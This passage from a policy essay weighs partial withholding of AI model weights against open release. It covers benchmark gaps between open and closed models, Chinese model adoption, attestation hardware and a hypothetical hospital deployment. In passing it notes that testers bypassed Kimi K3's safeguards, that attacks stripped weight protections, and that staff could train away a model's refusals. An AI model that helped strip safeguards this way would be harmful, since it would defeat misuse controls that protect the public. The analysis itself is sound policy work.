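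Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 of the company's exchanges with guests and hosts each day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with the developers and had paid them nothing.

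These customers would find a partly withheld model a poor substitute. They would need a contract and probably have to pay, and they could customize only what the provider allowed. They also couldn't share a complete working version. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen, and describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements and then to wider use.

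The committees' report also disputes the common assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind. In September, an American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered that model too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The gap of four to seven months in cyber skills is itself down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

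Other tests show a larger gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at developing attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop the testers. The Zhipu result concerns a different model, so both findings can be true.

The gap also varies with the task. Amazon (2026) compared open-weight and closed models when it released Ergo, its open-weight model, on December 1. The table shows the best open-weight result and the best closed result on four of its tests.

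| Test | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 71.3 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 77.9 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| AutomationBench-AA (automation) | 69.5 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 73.3 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Tasks from Amazon's own businesses | 85.3 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 65.4 (Ergo) |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 67.9 (GPT-6 Astra) | 35.7 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

Amazon had a commercial interest in the comparison and chose which closed models to include, but the differences between tests are large enough to matter. Withholding part of a model would do little to prevent misuse that depends on the skills in the first two rows, because a free model already has them. It could help much more in areas where closed models are well ahead, such as science.

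If open models stayed about six months behind closed ones, people would still have time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that people could use closed models during that time to get warning of dangers and help plan a response. A provider that hosts its whole model keeps the same lead, so partial withholding has to add enough local use to justify the greater risk of a leak, which would end the lead at once.

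The supply of free models could also change. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would make a partly withheld model more useful. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees want an American open-weight program, which would improve the free alternatives. But they also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which could create customers for a protected American model.

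### What users would give up

People who value open weights often want independence as much as local computing. Astral Codex Ten describes the choice as being between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", since only an open-weight model can belong to its user. In July, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter supporting open weights. Anthropic didn't sign, but said it supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities.

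Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that nobody can take a published model away from a user who has enough computing power to run it. They add that this makes users less dependent on others but not fully sovereign, because they may still rely on foreign chips and data centers. With a partly withheld model, users also depend on the provider. If the provider goes bankrupt, raises its prices or stops supporting an old version, they may no longer be able to use the part they downloaded.

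A provider's power to revoke a model can be a serious problem for governments. A US national-security memorandum from June 2026, which Commey summarizes, requires agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing systems the agencies rely on for their missions. A model that needs its provider to renew a key to keep working would be hard to reconcile with that rule unless the government controlled the key.

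Researchers would lose the ability to inspect the whole model, though Zingg and colleagues warn against treating weights like the source code of ordinary software. Reading billions of weights reveals much less about how a model will behave than reading code reveals about a program, and inspection can miss a hidden flaw. A provider could restore some access by letting approved researchers run experiments inside the protected machine, but it would then decide who could study its product and which experiments they could run.

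Attestation also gives chipmakers more power, since both users and providers must trust the companies that sign it. Gomes notes that NVIDIA designs most advanced AI chips and TSMC makes them, so an attestation system needs the cooperation of very few companies. The paper proposes regional bodies, under organizations such as the African Union, to check attestations and settle disputes. These bodies could spread control over the rules, but the same companies would still make the chips.

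Providers also have commercial reasons to withhold part of a model. Commey observes that controlled access protects a company's subscription income and keeps its customers dependent, whether or not the controls delay any attacker. A provider's claim that withholding prevents misuse therefore needs evidence of who was delayed and for how long.

### What recent policy work recommends

Most policy work on intermediate release concerns who should get a model, rather than how to divide or seal it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) recommend making access depend on demonstrated safety. For powerful models with clear scientific value, they suggest letting vetted researchers download the model, similar to UK Biobank's system for medical data. Others could experiment in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

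Neither option requires a split or an attestation. A vetted researcher receives a readable copy, so preventing misuse depends on the researcher's honesty and computer security. The paper also mentions encrypting weights so that only authorized users can modify the model, but describes such methods as early-stage.

Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones by risk. Under their framework, developers can publish green models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and to users of a hosted service, and its weights became public only after safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues mention hardware-controlled decryption as a future possibility, but their practical advice relies on staged and restricted access.

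Commey uses a mathematical model to compare four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. With wider ranges of assumptions, controlled access did best in 32.3%, almost level with open weights with safeguards. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right. Because none of the four policies is a split or attested release, the results are not direct evidence for or against partial withholding.

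Gomes goes furthest toward attestation and sees it as a way to keep models widely available. The paper proposes three initial rules for suitable hardware:

- It would keep a signed record of large training runs.
- It would tie the most capable models to particular attested machines, to prevent unauthorized copying.
- It would report its compliance regularly. A missed report would reduce what the hardware could do instead of shutting it down at once.

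Offline hardware could use temporary licenses. These rules would make powerful computing more visible and copying harder, but none would screen requests. Gomes acknowledges that older chips would remain outside the system for years. Those chips could run any model whose weights were already public.

The paper is partly out of date on the technology. It says protected hardware suits only smaller models because most of it covers only the CPU, but NVIDIA's protected GPUs have since run a model with 229 billion weights at close to normal speed. It also cites designs that disguise weights on users' devices as evidence that protection is possible on current hardware, but the attacks published in August and September 2026 removed similar disguises.

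### A hospital that wants a frontier model

Suppose a hospital wants a frontier model to summarize patients' records and help doctors with difficult diagnoses. It prefers to keep the records on site and needs the model to work when its internet connection fails. The table compares what the hospital could get from each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Where patients' records go | Works offline? | Can the hospital retrain the model? | What the provider controls |
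|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosting | to the provider, as readable text | no | only through the provider's service | filters, logs and bans |
| First and last layers at the hospital, the rest on the provider's server | to the provider, as activations that it can often turn back into text | no | only the exposed layers | bans, and possibly monitoring of activations |
| A few layers in a TEE at the hospital | nowhere | yes | almost all of it | copying; bans only if the TEE needs renewal |
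| Whole model in protected hardware at the hospital | nowhere | until the license expires | only if the approved software allows it | a built-in filter, updates, and bans when the license expires |
| Whole model in protected hardware at an independent data center | to the data center, encrypted | no | only if the approved software allows it | the same, with better protection against theft |
| Open-weight model | nowhere | yes | all of it | nothing |

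Splitting the layers over the network would meet neither of this hospital's needs. Keeping a few layers in a TEE would suit the hospital much better but would give the provider little control over misuse. Staff could probably train away the model's refusals, and no filter would check their requests.

Protected hardware that holds the whole model comes closest to satisfying both sides. The records stay in the building, and a filter checks every request without the provider seeing any of them. The filter only has to work against doctors and office staff, most of whom have no physical access to the server. A technician who can enter the server room is a greater threat because they could physically attack the hardware.

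The provider would know who its customer was, though. A hospital could lose its reputation and license over misuse, so it is a much safer recipient than an anonymous buyer. That safety comes from choosing customers carefully and would weaken if the provider sold the same system to thousands of organizations.

A model may be too large for some users to run locally, whether or not it is protected. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, according to Commey. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that it works best on Amazon's own chips. By contrast, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss runs on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. A small hospital may be able to afford hardware only for a model of that size, and would then have little use for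 a protected frontier model that needs much more.

A larger hospital could also wait for an open-weight model to catch up. If the gap in medicine were like the one AISI found in cybersecurity, the hospital would have a comparable model, without a license or a filter, in four to seven months. The wait might be longer for help with difficult diagnoses, judging by the gap in science.

The hospital might do best to use the protected model for cases that need its extra ability and a smaller open-weight model for routine summaries. The open-weight model would keep working if the license expired during a long network failure. It could also help staff analyze a cyberattack on the hospital if the protected model's filter blocked their requests.
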